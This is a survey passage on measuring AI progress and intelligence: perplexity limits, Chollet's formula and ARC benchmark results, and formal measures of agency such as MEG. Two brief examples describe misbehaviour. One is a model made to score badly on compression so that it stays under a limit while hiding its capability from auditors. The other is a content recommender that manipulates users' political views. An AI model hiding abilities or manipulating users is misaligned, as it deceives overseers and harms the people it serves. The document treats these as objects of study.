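Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated how much progress would continue under a limit on perplexity. He took 19 reasoning models with public weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026, and measured each base model's perplexity on text newer than its training data, correcting for differences in how the models split text. A linear formula using perplexity and release date accounts for 90% of the variation in the models' scores on Epoch's index. At a fixed perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best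 open models overall. Perplexity on code, web text and other data gave similar results, which is some evidence against the worry that OpenAI's curve reflects only more training on code.

Ivanov concludes that a limit on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress, with a confidence interval from 35% to 75% of the current speed. He is unsure whether this applies to the leading companies. The estimate might overstate the slowdown, because companies that could no longer improve pretraining would put more effort into everything else.

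A limit also reverses the incentive behind a compression test. Yoran and colleagues say that nobody can game their metric. This is true when the goal is a high score, because a model can't pretend to have found a shorter program than it has, so good compression proves an ability to predict. But a company trying to stay under a limit can easily make a model compress badly, so bad compression doesn't prove that the model lacks this ability. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to any text that contains a Z, so its perplexity on such text is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable.

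Larsen and colleagues expect auditors to notice such an obvious trick, and perhaps to uncover subtler ones by training the model further to bring out hidden abilities. They worry more that companies would keep discovering better training methods under the limit and then make a sudden jump once it ended. They also think further training may already be enough to turn today's pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher. They still support the proposal as an imperfect limit that others could improve, provided that a reasonable third party, which Pachocki does not name, decides who has crossed it.

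## Chollet's definition of intelligence and the ARC benchmarks

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts after training, regardless of how much data it was trained on. François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, thought that a measure of intelligence should give a lower score to a system that needed more training data to reach the same skill. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, and expresses this definition as a formula based on Kolmogorov complexity. The paper also introduced the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of grid puzzles that became one of the best-known AI benchmarks. Scoring a system on ARC does not involve computing the formula or any of its complexity terms.

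Chollet's definition divides by what a system started with because developers can raise skill without raising intelligence. ARC Prize, the organisation that now runs the benchmark, explains that developers with unlimited training data or unlimited built-in knowledge can "buy" any level of skill at a task. A chess program that wins every game may only show how much data or knowledge its developers gave it.

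### The formula

In Chollet's model, a learner trains on some situations from a task and then produces a program that must handle new situations on its own. Let $S$ be the shortest program that reaches a required skill level $\theta$ in the new situations, and let $S_{\text{train}}$ be the shortest program that does as well as possible in the training situations. $L_0$ is the learner before training, and $K(x \mid y)$ is the length of the shortest program that outputs $x$ from input $y$.

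Generalisation difficulty is the share of the solution that is still missing for someone who has both the learner and the program that fits the training situations:

$$GD = \frac{K(S \mid S_{\text{train}}, L_0)}{K(S)}$$

It is close to 0 if the training program also works in the new situations, or if the learner contained the solution from the start.

The priors term is the share of the solution that the learner already contained:

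$$P = \frac{K(S) - K(S \mid L_0)}{K(S)}$$

Experience adds up the relevant information that the learner receives during training. At step $t$ the learner is in state $L_t$ and receives data $d_t$:

$$E = \frac{1}{K(S)} \sum_t \big[\, K(S \mid L_t) - K(S \mid L_t, d_t) \,\big]$$

Irrelevant data adds nothing, and neither does data that tells the learner what it already knows.

The intelligence of the learner over a range of tasks is then

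$$I = \underset{T}{\text{Avg}}\; \Big[\, \omega_T\, \theta_T \sum_C p_C\, \frac{GD}{P + E} \,\Big]$$

where $C$ runs over the training courses from which the learner reaches the required skill, $p_C$ is the probability of each course, and $\omega_T$ is the value that somebody places on task $T$. A learner scores high if it masters valuable tasks that demand a lot of generalisation, starting from little knowledge and seeing little data. The formula has no universal range of tasks like Legg and Hutter's, so whoever uses it has to choose one. It also leaves out computing power, time and energy, which Chollet mentions as possible additions.

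Every term of the fraction is uncomputable because it is defined using Kolmogorov complexities. The terms are limit computable at best, since $P$ and $E$ contain differences of complexities and $GD$ is a ratio. For a large language model, computing $P$ would require finding the shortest program that extracts a solution from perhaps a trillion bits of weights.

### Three learners and one puzzle

Suppose a puzzle comes with three examples. Each input grid contains several small shapes and one large shape, which turns blue in the output. On some reference machine, the shortest program that fits the examples turns every shape of more than six cells blue. The test grid has three shapes that large, but only the largest should turn blue. The correct program has to compare the shapes, and its shortest version is 100 bits long.

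A quick learner starts with some idea of what a shape is, so it has 80 of the solution's 100 bits left to learn, and it learns them all in one pass through the examples. With the training program, it would still lack 40 bits. A slow learner starts with the same knowledge but has to go through the examples three times before it learns anything. A drilled learner has already practised on thousands of similar puzzles, so it lacks only 10 bits at the start, and 5 once it has the training program.

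| Learner | Generalisation difficulty | Priors | Experience | $GD/(P+E)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 0.40 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.40 |
| Slow | 0.40 | 0.2 | 2.4 | 0.15 |
| Drilled | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.05 |

All three solve the puzzle, so they get the same score on a test that counts solved puzzles, but the formula scores the quick learner eight times as high as the drilled one.

For both the quick learner and the drilled learner, priors and experience add up to 1. The same holds for any learner that wastes nothing and ends up with the shortest solution, because any part of the solution it lacked at the start must have come from the data. Such learners all have the same denominator, so their ranking depends only on generalisation difficulty.

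One can also reject the definition without objecting to the mathematics. *On a measure of intelligence*, a 2024 dialogue, doubts that intelligence in the everyday sense is just efficiency in acquiring skills, though it accepts this efficiency as a sign of intelligence.

### How people make and score ARC puzzles

The original corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, has 1,000 puzzles, 200 of which Chollet kept private. Each puzzle shows about three pairs of input and output grids, followed by a new input grid. The test-taker has to find the rule and draw the new output, choosing its size and the color of every cell. A single wrong cell makes the answer incorrect, and the score is the share of puzzles solved.

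Chollet wanted the hand-designed ARC puzzles to require only what psychologists call core knowledge. People acquire this knowledge very early in life, and it includes the ideas that objects persist and that one shape can be inside another.

*ARC-AGI-2* (2025) keeps the grids and principles of the first version but is meant to have a wider range of difficulty and fewer puzzles that trivial methods can solve. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that a puzzle takes people about 30 seconds in the first version and about 300 seconds in the second. More than 400 untrained people took part in calibrating the second version.

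ARC-AGI-3, which the foundation launched in March 2026, replaces puzzles with small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or says what counts as winning. The score depends on how many actions the player needs. If people need $h$ actions for a level and the AI system needs $a$, the system gets

$$\min\left(1.15,\ \frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

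for that level. Twice as many actions as a person therefore earns 25%, and ten times as many earns 1%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1 to 5, so a system that finishes only the first three, with twice the human number of actions, scores $0.25 \times 6/15$, or 10%.

The human figure $h$ is roughly the median among players who finished the level. The foundation says that people can solve all the games, but to include a game it required only that at least two out of ten people finish every level. A score of 100% therefore means matching people who were good enough to finish, a higher standard than matching the average player.

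### What the benchmark kept from the definition

In *Artificiality's First Exam*, his October 2026 paper on the C-test, Hernández-Orallo writes that ARC grew out of algorithmic information theory but that the formalism "plays no operative role in the test". He has a stake in the comparison because he co-invented the C-test, a rival test whose difficulty values do come from the theory, but the table supports his claim.

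| In the formula | In the benchmark |
|---|---|
| Range of tasks | Grid puzzles and games that people can solve |
| Value of each task | Every puzzle or game counts equally |
| Generalisation difficulty | Not calculated; designers try to make tasks novel and keep some private |
| Priors | A published list of the knowledge a task may require, but no measure of what a system brings |
| Experience | A few examples per puzzle, or the number of actions in a game; earlier training is free |

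Chollet was open about this. Among ARC's weaknesses he lists that generalisation "is not quantified" and that nobody had yet established the test's validity.

The foundation applies part of the theory in one place, when it checks that two games for ARC-AGI-3 are different enough. It asks whether a single program could solve both while being at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. This is an informal comparison of joint and separate complexity, using programs that somebody has actually written instead of the shortest possible ones. The check is very lenient. Suppose the shortest solution to each game has 400 lines. A program that solves both games also solves each of them, so it must have at least 400 lines, which is exactly half of 800. Two games can therefore fail only if they are near-duplicates or if the separate solutions were longer than necessary.

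The ideas behind Chollet's formal definition had more influence than its notation. He gave only a few examples, stated the required knowledge and hid some of the puzzles because he wanted to control for experience and priors. Hernández-Orallo's remark is right about the scoring but would be too strong as a claim about the design.

Efficiency has also changed its meaning. In Chollet's formula, it means acquiring a skill from little information. On its *Leaderboard*, ARC Prize plots scores against dollars per task and calls this relationship "a key measure of efficiency", but the formula has no term for the cost of computation. Counting actions, as ARC-AGI-3 does, is closer to the formula's experience term, since each action gives the player new information. This rule does not count internal computation, as *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out, so a system can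 compute for an hour before each move without losing points.

### From 3% to 95.8%

*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey, reports that scores on ARC-AGI-1 stayed below 20% until 2024. The winner of the first competition, in 2020, had scored about that much by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. Scores rose much faster from 2024 onward.

| Date | Test | System | Score |
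|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | Competition entry that trains further during the test | 53.5% |
| May 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | OpenAI's o3 | 3% |
| 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | Competition winner, NVARC | 24% |
| November 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8% |
| December 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 | Competition winner, Fields Model | 91.25% |
| March 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | Claude Opus 4.6, the best of four frontier models | 0.5% |
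| September 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7%, or 99.9% with an adapted setup |
| November 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3%, or 100% with an adapted setup |
| December 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | Competition winner, Tufa Labs | 72.56% |

Zvi Mowshowitz quotes ARC Prize's November figures in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) also reports that the model was the first to reach 100%. Faisal (2026) gives the December results in *ARC Prize 2026*. The rows are not strictly comparable, because competition entries run offline on limited hardware and are tested on a different private set from the commercial models.

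Much of a model's score on ARC-AGI-3 depends on what it can remember between moves. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) described a test in which GPT-5.6 Sol kept its earlier reasoning and condensed long conversations instead of losing them. With these settings, it finished all six levels of a game in which no frontier model had passed the first level under the official setup. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that, with medium reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra scored 38.6% when it could carry forward only notes it had chosen to keep, and 98.4% when its reasoning stayed available. The first run cost about $48,000 and the second about $19,000.

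Sources disagree about which score counts. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* treats the standard setup as the one the benchmark supports. Chollet, however, ruled out software made for the benchmark but accepted general settings that every customer can use, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. His position seems better here because the human players also remembered what they had been thinking a move earlier.

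Software made for the benchmark can raise a model's score on one game without helping it on another. The foundation reports that on a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% by itself and 97.1% with a program that researchers at Duke University had built around it. On another game, it scored 0% with and without the program. In Chollet's terms, the researchers had supplied priors that fitted only the first game.

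### Whether the definition foresaw any of this

The formula compares existing learners and does not imply that scores on ARC-AGI-2 would rise from 3% to 95.8% in eighteen months. Chollet's broader idea, that having a skill differs from acquiring one, predicted results better. Between 2019 and 2024, language models improved enormously through more training data but remained poor at ARC-AGI-1. Scores jumped only when systems began to adapt during the test, either by further training or by reasoning at length before answering. The ARC Prize Foundation counts this as evidence of predictive power, and it is the best evidence available. But the distinction does not require Kolmogorov complexity. Psychologists had long used unfamiliar visual puzzles, such as Raven's matrices, to test reasoning rather than knowledge.

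The definition is more useful for explaining why a high score may mislead. The foundation believes that frontier models overfitted the first two versions, by accident or on purpose. A developer can have a model generate new puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning, and repeat this millions of times. Eventually the private puzzles resemble something the model has practiced. As evidence, the foundation cites a run in which Google's Gemini 3 used ARC's color code (3 for green, 6 for magenta), although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the code. This shows that ARC data was in the training material, but not how many of the private puzzles Gemini 3 could have solved without it.

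GPT-6.2 Astra's 95.8% could therefore reflect quick learning or extensive practice, and nobody can compute $P$, the term that would settle the question. The foundation instead made the private games in ARC-AGI-3 unlike the public ones, so that practice would help less. The rapid rise in scores on that test is harder to attribute to practice, though specialised work still improves results. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system, built on an open model, that scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-3. The system never trained on the test games, but it kept files of confirmed rules and rejected hypotheses. Frieder attributes the result to many separate choices in design and training.

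A few researchers have tried to limit priors and experience, which fits the definition more closely. *Explore Before You Solve* (2026) lists several such systems. One has only 7 million parameters and gets about 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. Another, CompressARC, searches for a short description of a single puzzle and gets between 20% and 34% on ARC-AGI-1. Compression is used here in the solver, though not in the test. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, trained a small network from scratch in an hour and a half, and argues that the benchmark is still far from solved if solvers must use data efficiently.

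Case and Danger's program, described in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, uses no neural network. It searches for short rules using hand-written pattern detectors, and solves 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at $0.000035 each. The NVARC system that won in 2025 cost $0.20 per puzzle, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). Vakde's network solves about half as many ARC-AGI-2 puzzles as Case and Danger's program, but it had to learn what Case and Danger built into theirs. Chollet's formula was meant for this kind of comparison, but the comparison can't be carried out.

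Evidence that ARC scores predict anything else is mixed. The foundation says that ARC-AGI-1 detected the arrival of reasoning models, which later became useful programming tools. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, found little agreement between ARC scores and either LMArena, where people vote for the answer they prefer, or tests of practical tasks such as answering questions. People's votes also reward style, so disagreement with LMArena is only weak evidence against ARC, but disagreement with the practical tests is stronger evidence. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, calls the model's ARC result impressive but still expects many failures on open-ended real-world tasks.

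The foundation does not treat the benchmark as a measure of intelligence as Chollet defines it. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that can match the learning efficiency of humans, and gives Chollet's definition as the formal version. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* quotes the foundation's president, Greg Kamradt, as saying that the model was "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". But his colleague Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", according to The Next Web.

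## Measuring agency by comparing descriptions of behaviour

In every test described so far, the examiner supplies the goal, such as obtaining a reward, finding the next letter in a series or solving a puzzle. Someone watching an unfamiliar system must first work out whether it is pursuing a goal at all. We can predict a system from its physical construction, or we can take what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance and predict it as if it were a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Dennett argued that we are justified in ascribing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict what it will do.

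In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) turned this idea into a calculation. They call a system a device to the extent that a direct rule from inputs to outputs describes it best, and an agent to the extent that a goal does. One of their examples is a falling stone, which is best described as a device because Newton's laws explain why its path is a parabola and a "want" to reach the ground does not. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "start heating when it is too cold" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. Another of their examples is the neural network that chooses moves in AlphaGo, DeepMind's go program, which reacts to each position and can play well without searching ahead. It is still better described as an agent, because "it wants to win at go" is very short and a mechanical description would be an enormous list of weights.

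But the short description of AlphaGo is hard to use. To predict a move from the goal, an observer has to know which moves are good, and computing perfect play in go is intractable.

### Two mixtures and Bayes' rule

The observer records a sequence of inputs $x$ and outputs $y$. A device $d$ is any rule that gives probabilities for the next output from the history so far. An agent has a utility function $u$, which says how good each outcome is, and a policy $\pi_u$ that mostly picks the best action for $u$. Orseau and colleagues combine all the devices into one weighted average and all the agents into another:

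$$M_d(y \mid x) = \sum_d w_d\, d(y \mid x) \qquad M_g(y \mid x) = \sum_u w_u\, \pi_u(y \mid x)$$

The weights $w$ in each average add up to 1. If agents and devices start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the system is an agent:

$$P(\text{agent} \mid x, y) = \frac{M_g(y \mid x)}{M_d(y \mid x) + M_g(y \mid x)}$$

For example, if the agents together give the observed behaviour a probability of 1 in 1,000 and the devices give it 1 in 9,000, the system is an agent with probability 0.9.

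The agents can make mistakes. Each one picks a best action with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and some other action otherwise, and the probability of the observed actions is averaged over all values of $\varepsilon$ from 0 to 1. If all $T$ observed actions are best for a goal, this average is $1/(T+1)$, divided by the number of equally good actions at each step. A 20-step trip with no mistakes or ties therefore has probability 1/21 under that goal, while moving at random in four directions would produce it less than once in a trillion tries.

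### The gridworld results

Orseau and colleagues tested the calculation in a small grid with walls and four colored balloons. A triangle moves through the grid along a path the experimenter chooses. The balloons are the only possible goals. A device's input is the content of the cell ahead (a wall, nothing, or one of the balloons) and the last move, which gives 24 possible contexts. Each context allows four moves, so there are $4^{24}$, or about 280 trillion, deterministic rules.

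The device mixture averages over all such rules, including random ones, by counting the moves made in each context. If the triangle has made the same move on all $k$ earlier visits to a context, the mixture gives that move a probability of $(k+1)/(k+4)$ on the next visit. A tight loop of four moves, repeated for 25 steps, visits each of four contexts about six times. The mixture gives this path a probability of about 1 in 70 million, compared with 1 in $10^{15}$ for moving at random.

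The table gives the results as negative log-likelihoods, which are minus the natural logarithm of each probability. Lower values mean better predictions, and each unit of difference changes the odds by a factor of about 2.7. The last column gives the odds implied by the two values before it.

| Behavior | Device | Agent | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device, 290 million to 1 |
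| Going straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent, 940 to 1 |
| Reaching a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent, 98,000 to 1 |
| Turning at every wall | 20.09 | 45.55 | Device, 110 billion to 1 |
| Heading for one balloon, then for another | 64.49 | 30.30 | Agent, 700 trillion to 1 |
| Moving at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device, 12 to 1 |

Two of the posterior probabilities printed in the paper do not match its likelihoods. The printed figure for running in circles corresponds to odds of about 270 million to 1, which differs only slightly from the odds calculated from the likelihoods. The printed figure for turning at walls corresponds to odds of 31 million to 1, which is several thousand times too low if the likelihoods are right. The triangle counts as a device in both cases, whichever figures are correct.

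All six verdicts are plausible, but the odds do not measure how agent-like a system is. The clumsy trip to a balloon gets odds about 100 times as high as the direct one only because it is longer and provides more evidence. The result for random moves is even less informative, because a rule that gives each of the four moves a probability of 1/4 would score 138.6, better than either mixture. Both mixtures have to learn from the data that the moves are random, and odds of 12 to 1 show only that the devices approximate random moves slightly better.

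The strong result in favour of an agent for changing balloons depends on what the observer assumes about agents. Orseau and colleagues allowed the agent to switch goals, with a probability that falls over time as $1/(t+1)$. Without switching, the agent value rises from 30.30 to 92.14, and the same path is classified as a device, with odds of a trillion to 1.

The experiment also could not reveal anything unexpected about the triangle, because the experimenters chose how it would move. Orseau and colleagues suggest checking whether the calculation agrees with human judgments of agency, but they did not run such a study.

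### What the chosen classes contribute

In the gridworld, the agents have the whole map, and an algorithm computes their best route to each balloon in advance, whereas the devices sense only one cell. A path around several corners therefore looks purposeful partly because no device in the class can determine where it is.

A richer class of devices could change the result. Suppose that a device's moves can depend on its position, and that the triangle repeatedly makes the same 20-step trip to a balloon. At ten of the steps two moves are equally good, and the triangle always makes the same choice between them. The goal does not explain these choices, so the agent mixture loses a factor of 2 at each of them on every trip. The device mixture predicts badly at first but gradually learns the route. By the formulas above, the agent description is favoured for the first 20 trips and the device description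 from the 21st. After 30 trips the odds are about $10^{19}$ to 1 for a device, even though the triangle has pursued its goal perfectly throughout.

One could object to choosing the classes by hand, which a universal version would avoid. Orseau and colleagues describe such a version, which uses Solomonoff's prior for the devices and a prior of the same kind for the reward functions. This amounts to running AIXI backwards, inferring the goal from the actions.

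But the universal class of devices includes programs that plan. Suppose a goal takes 50 bits to describe and a general planning program takes 300. A device that works out the best action for this goal and then takes it can be described in about 350 bits, and it makes the same predictions as the agent. The device mixture therefore assigns the behavior at least $2^{-300}$ times the probability that this agent does, so the odds in the agent's favor can never exceed about $2^{300}$ to 1, however long the observer watches. This is an instance of the invariance theorem, with the planning program as the interpreter.

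A limit of $2^{300}$ to 1 is high enough to allow a clear verdict. However, the limit depends on the length of the planning program, not on the system being observed. On a reference machine with planning built in, the extra length could be a single bit, and the odds in favor of any behavior being an agent's could then never exceed 2 to 1.

A description of a device can also be translated into a description of an agent, since any device can be described as an agent whose goal is to do exactly what that device does. So in the universal version, every device has both descriptions, and the difference in their lengths depends on the language.

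Orseau and colleagues considered replacing Solomonoff's prior with the speed prior, which penalises long running times. The speed prior penalises a device for the time it spends planning but does not penalise the agent description for planning, so almost everything starts to look like an agent. Their remedy is to penalise goals more heavily, for example by counting a goal's length twice.

In a hypothetical example, a reflex rule that takes 30 bits and runs for $2^{10}$ steps has a complexity of 40 bits when described as a device, and 35 bits when described as an agent whose goal is to follow the rule. A real planner with a 20-bit goal and a 10-bit planning routine that runs for $2^{20}$ steps has a complexity of 50 bits as a device and 20 bits as an agent.

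| System | Cost as a device | As an agent, goal counted once | Counted twice | Counted three times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflex rule | 40 | 35 | 70 | 105 |
| Planner | 50 | 20 | 40 | 60 |

Counting the goal once classifies even the reflex rule as an agent. Counting it twice gives the intuitive answer for both systems, and counting it three times classifies the planner as a device. The theory doesn't determine the right factor, so someone has to set it by hand, using cases where they already know the answer.

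### Kosoy's criterion

The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy compares a goal with the difficulty of achieving it instead of with a rival description. Her proposal appears in *the learning theoretic agenda status 2023*, a survey of open problems in the theory of agents. One version gives a policy $\pi$ the score

$$g'(\pi) = \sup_{U,M} \left( \log_2 \frac{1}{\Pr_{\pi'}\big[\,\pi' \text{ does at least as well as } \pi\,\big]} - K(U,M) \right)$$

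Here $U$ is a computable utility function and $M$ is a universal machine that determines the agent's prior beliefs. Each pair $(U, M)$ is one interpretation of the policy as an agent with goals and beliefs. The comparison policy $\pi'$ is drawn from a universal prior over policies. "Does at least as well" means that $\pi'$ has at least as high an expected utility as the agent's policy, under $U$ and the prior of $M$. The supremum is the highest score over all interpretations.

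Suppose that only one random policy in $2^{60}$ does as well as a certain robot at keeping a greenhouse warm, and that this goal and the robot's prior together take 25 bits to describe. The robot then scores at least $60 - 25 = 35$. For the trivial goal "do exactly what the robot does", this difference is close to zero. If the robot's policy has a complexity of 60 bits, a random policy matches it about once in $2^{60}$ tries, but the goal also takes about 60 bits to describe.

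Kosoy slightly prefers another version, which replaces rarity with the complexity of the simplest policy that does as well:

$$g(\pi) = \sup_{U,M} \left( \min_{\pi' \text{ as good as } \pi} K(\pi') - K(U,M) \right)$$

It is an open problem whether the two versions always agree to within a constant. A computable policy's score under the second version is at most its complexity plus a constant. AIXI's score is infinite. Kosoy interprets the score as the number of bits in a policy's description that contribute to its agency.

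This criterion is much less sensitive to the choice of reference machine than the universal intelligence measure is. Changing the machine used to measure complexity changes $g$ by at most a constant, because the formula ranges over every possible prior for the agent. A dogmatic prior can make doing nothing the best policy, but it cannot give that policy a high score, because a very short program can implement it.

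Nobody can compute a program's score, and in general nobody can prove that it is high, even with the full source code. In any given formal theory, a proof that some program scores above a million would also prove that the program's policy has a complexity of nearly a million bits. Chaitin's theorem rules out such proofs beyond a fixed limit.

A commenter on *the learning theoretic agenda status 2023* also pointed out a more basic flaw in the criterion. Explicit search algorithms have short descriptions, so a program that pursues its goal by brute force may get a low score. Such a program can search extremely far ahead without becoming much longer, because a few symbols can specify an enormous search depth.

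The problem extends to systems that do not use brute force. Given unlimited time, a program of a few thousand bits could play go perfectly by examining every line of play. The simplest policy that does as well as AlphaGo at the goal of winning at go therefore has at most a few thousand bits. The knowledge in AlphaGo's network adds nothing to its score under that goal, even though the short program would in practice never finish choosing its first move.

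Kosoy agrees with the objection and describes the version without limits on computation as a toy model. A more realistic version would penalise a policy for the computation it uses. An earlier definition of hers includes a penalty for the time and memory used both to run the policy and to prepare it in advance. Exhaustive search then incurs a very large penalty, while a system that plays well with little computation can get a high score. But the sizes of the penalties are free parameters, so someone again has to choose how many seconds of computation count the same as one bit of description.

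The criterion bears on a dispute about whether behaviour can reveal goals. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann argued that it can't without further assumptions, since any behaviour is optimal for the trivial goal of behaving that way. Kosoy replies that a penalty on complicated goals excludes the trivial one. However, several simple goals may still fit the behaviour equally well. Kosoy first conjectured that an ideal agent's policy would determine its utility function almost uniquely. A reader noticed that changing the utilities of outcomes that follow an action the agent never takes can leave the same policy optimal. Kosoy accepted that the conjecture was false as stated and suggested that other versions might hold.

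### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), which measures how much better a goal predicts a system's decisions than chance does, and does not use Kolmogorov complexity.

To do this they need to know what a goal predicts. An ideal agent would always take the best action, but real agents have different levels of skill. For each level of expected utility, MacDermott and colleagues therefore use the most random policy that achieves it, which assumes nothing about the system beyond its goal and its level of success. In a Markov decision process, where the next state depends only on the current state and action, these policies have the form

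$$\pi_\beta(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta Q_\beta(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q_\beta(s,a')}}$$

where $Q_\beta(s,a)$ is a measure of the future utility to expect after action $a$ in state $s$. The number $\beta$ represents rationality. At 0 the policy is completely random, and as $\beta$ grows, it concentrates on the best action. Negative values favor the worst actions.

The score of a policy $\pi$ for a goal $U$ is

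$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_\beta\; \mathbf{E}_\pi \left[ \sum_t \left( \ln \pi_\beta(a_t \mid s_t) - \ln \frac{1}{n_t} \right) \right]$$

where $n_t$ is the number of actions available at step $t$.

MacDermott and colleagues illustrate this with a mouse that sees cheese on its left or right and then moves left or right. Getting the cheese is worth +1 and missing it −1. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best prediction gives that move a probability of 0.8, which happens at $\beta = \ln 2$. The average log-probability is then $0.8 \ln 0.8 + 0.2 \ln 0.2 = -0.50$. Predicting each move with probability 0.5 gives $\ln 0.5 = -0.69$. The mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always gets the cheese has the highest possible score, 0.69.

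A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behavior is just as unlikely to be an accident. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could add a minus sign in such cases. Multiplying all the utilities by 2 does not change the score, because the best $\beta$ is half as large. A system always scores zero for a goal it cannot influence.

The highest possible score grows with the number of decisions, so raw scores from tasks of different lengths aren't comparable. A mouse that makes 100 perfect two-way choices scores 69.3. MacDermott and colleagues interpret MEG as the amount of evidence for a goal-directed policy over a random one, and more decisions can provide more evidence. The odds in *Agents and Devices* grew with the length of the path for the same reason.

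*Agents and Devices* compares a goal-based description of behaviour with input-output rules, whereas MEG compares it with chance. MEG therefore avoids the interpreter problem, because its comparison includes no device that could match the agent's predictions by planning. However, it also loses the distinction between agents and devices, since it can show that behaviour serves a goal but not that the goal describes the behaviour better than a rule does. A thermostat that always switches correctly gets the highest possible score for keeping the temperature near its setting, even though a one-line rule describes it equally well.

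### Computing MEG, with and without a known goal

If the goal is known and the world is small, a simple algorithm finds the score. It picks a starting value of $\beta$, computes $Q_\beta$ by working back from the last step, and compares the expected utility of the resulting policy with that of the system. It then raises $\beta$ if the system's expected utility is higher and lowers it if the system's is lower. In the mouse example, starting at $\beta = 0$ gives an expected utility of 0, while the mouse's is $0.8 - 0.2 = 0.6$, so the algorithm raises $\beta$ until the policy's expected utility is also 0.6. Predictive accuracy has a single peak as $\beta$ varies, so the search can't get stuck at the wrong value.

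The observer must be able to run other policies in the same environment. Recordings of the system's behavior are not enough.

MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG in CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 cells. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right corner. The top-row cells between these corners are a cliff, and a wind sometimes pushes the agent up towards it. The agent receives a reward of 10 at the goal, -10 at the cliff and -1 in every other cell.

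The first experiment replaced a growing share of the best policy's moves, from 10% to 90%, with random ones. MEG fell towards zero, as it should. The second experiment made the task easier by extending the goal from one cell to as many as four, and measured the best policy for each version. MEG for the true goal fell as the task got easier, although the policy was optimal every time, because success is weaker evidence that a system is pursuing the goal when many policies succeed.

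If the goal is unknown, the algorithm has to search for the utility function that best predicts the behavior. MacDermott and colleagues represented utility functions over the cells with a small neural network and adjusted it together with $\beta$. In the task with the enlarged goal, this version of the score stayed high because the best policy always went to the nearest goal cells, so the search found a narrower goal that predicted the moves better than the true one. This small example shows that the measure can reveal something absent from the task's specification, and that the best-fitting goal may not be the one that produced the behavior.

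The search over utility functions can stop at one of many local peaks and miss the highest, so its result is only a lower bound on MEG. Two systems' lower bounds can't establish which has the higher MEG, and the same problem affects universal intelligence scores approximated from below. A low result could mean that the system has no goal or that the search failed to find its goal.

The other obstacle is the amount of computation required. CliffWorld has 40 cells, and the algorithm computes a value for each at every adjustment. A world with 100 features that can each be on or off has $2^{100}$ states, or about $10^{30}$. Sampling can replace the full calculation, but then even the lower bound is approximate. MEG is therefore computable but may be intractable in realistic settings, as MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge.

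### Choosing what the goal may be about

MEG also requires the observer to choose which variables the goal can refer to. Every deterministic policy has the highest possible score towards its own actions, because some utility function rewards exactly those actions. MacDermott and colleagues therefore warn that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would reveal very little. They exclude this trivial goal by restricting the variables, whereas Kosoy excludes it by penalising complexity. Their method is computable, but it depends on the observer choosing the right variables. For example, the score may be misleadingly low if a content recommender is manipulating its users' political views and the observer measures only clicks.

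One theorem about MEG makes the choice of variables somewhat easier. Suppose a system's decisions can affect next week's state of the world only through tomorrow's. Then the system is at least as goal-directed towards tomorrow's state as towards next week's. An observer can therefore find signs of a long-term goal without waiting for the outcome. The theorem also means that MEG may not distinguish a final goal from a means to it.

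The score applies only to situations the system encounters. Two policies that differ in a single decision at the start may end up in different parts of the world and get completely different scores. A system trained where the cheese is always in the brightest corner might score highly for seeking cheese, then ignore the cheese when someone moves the light. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that changing the environment could separate true goals from those that fit by coincidence, but they leave this to later work.

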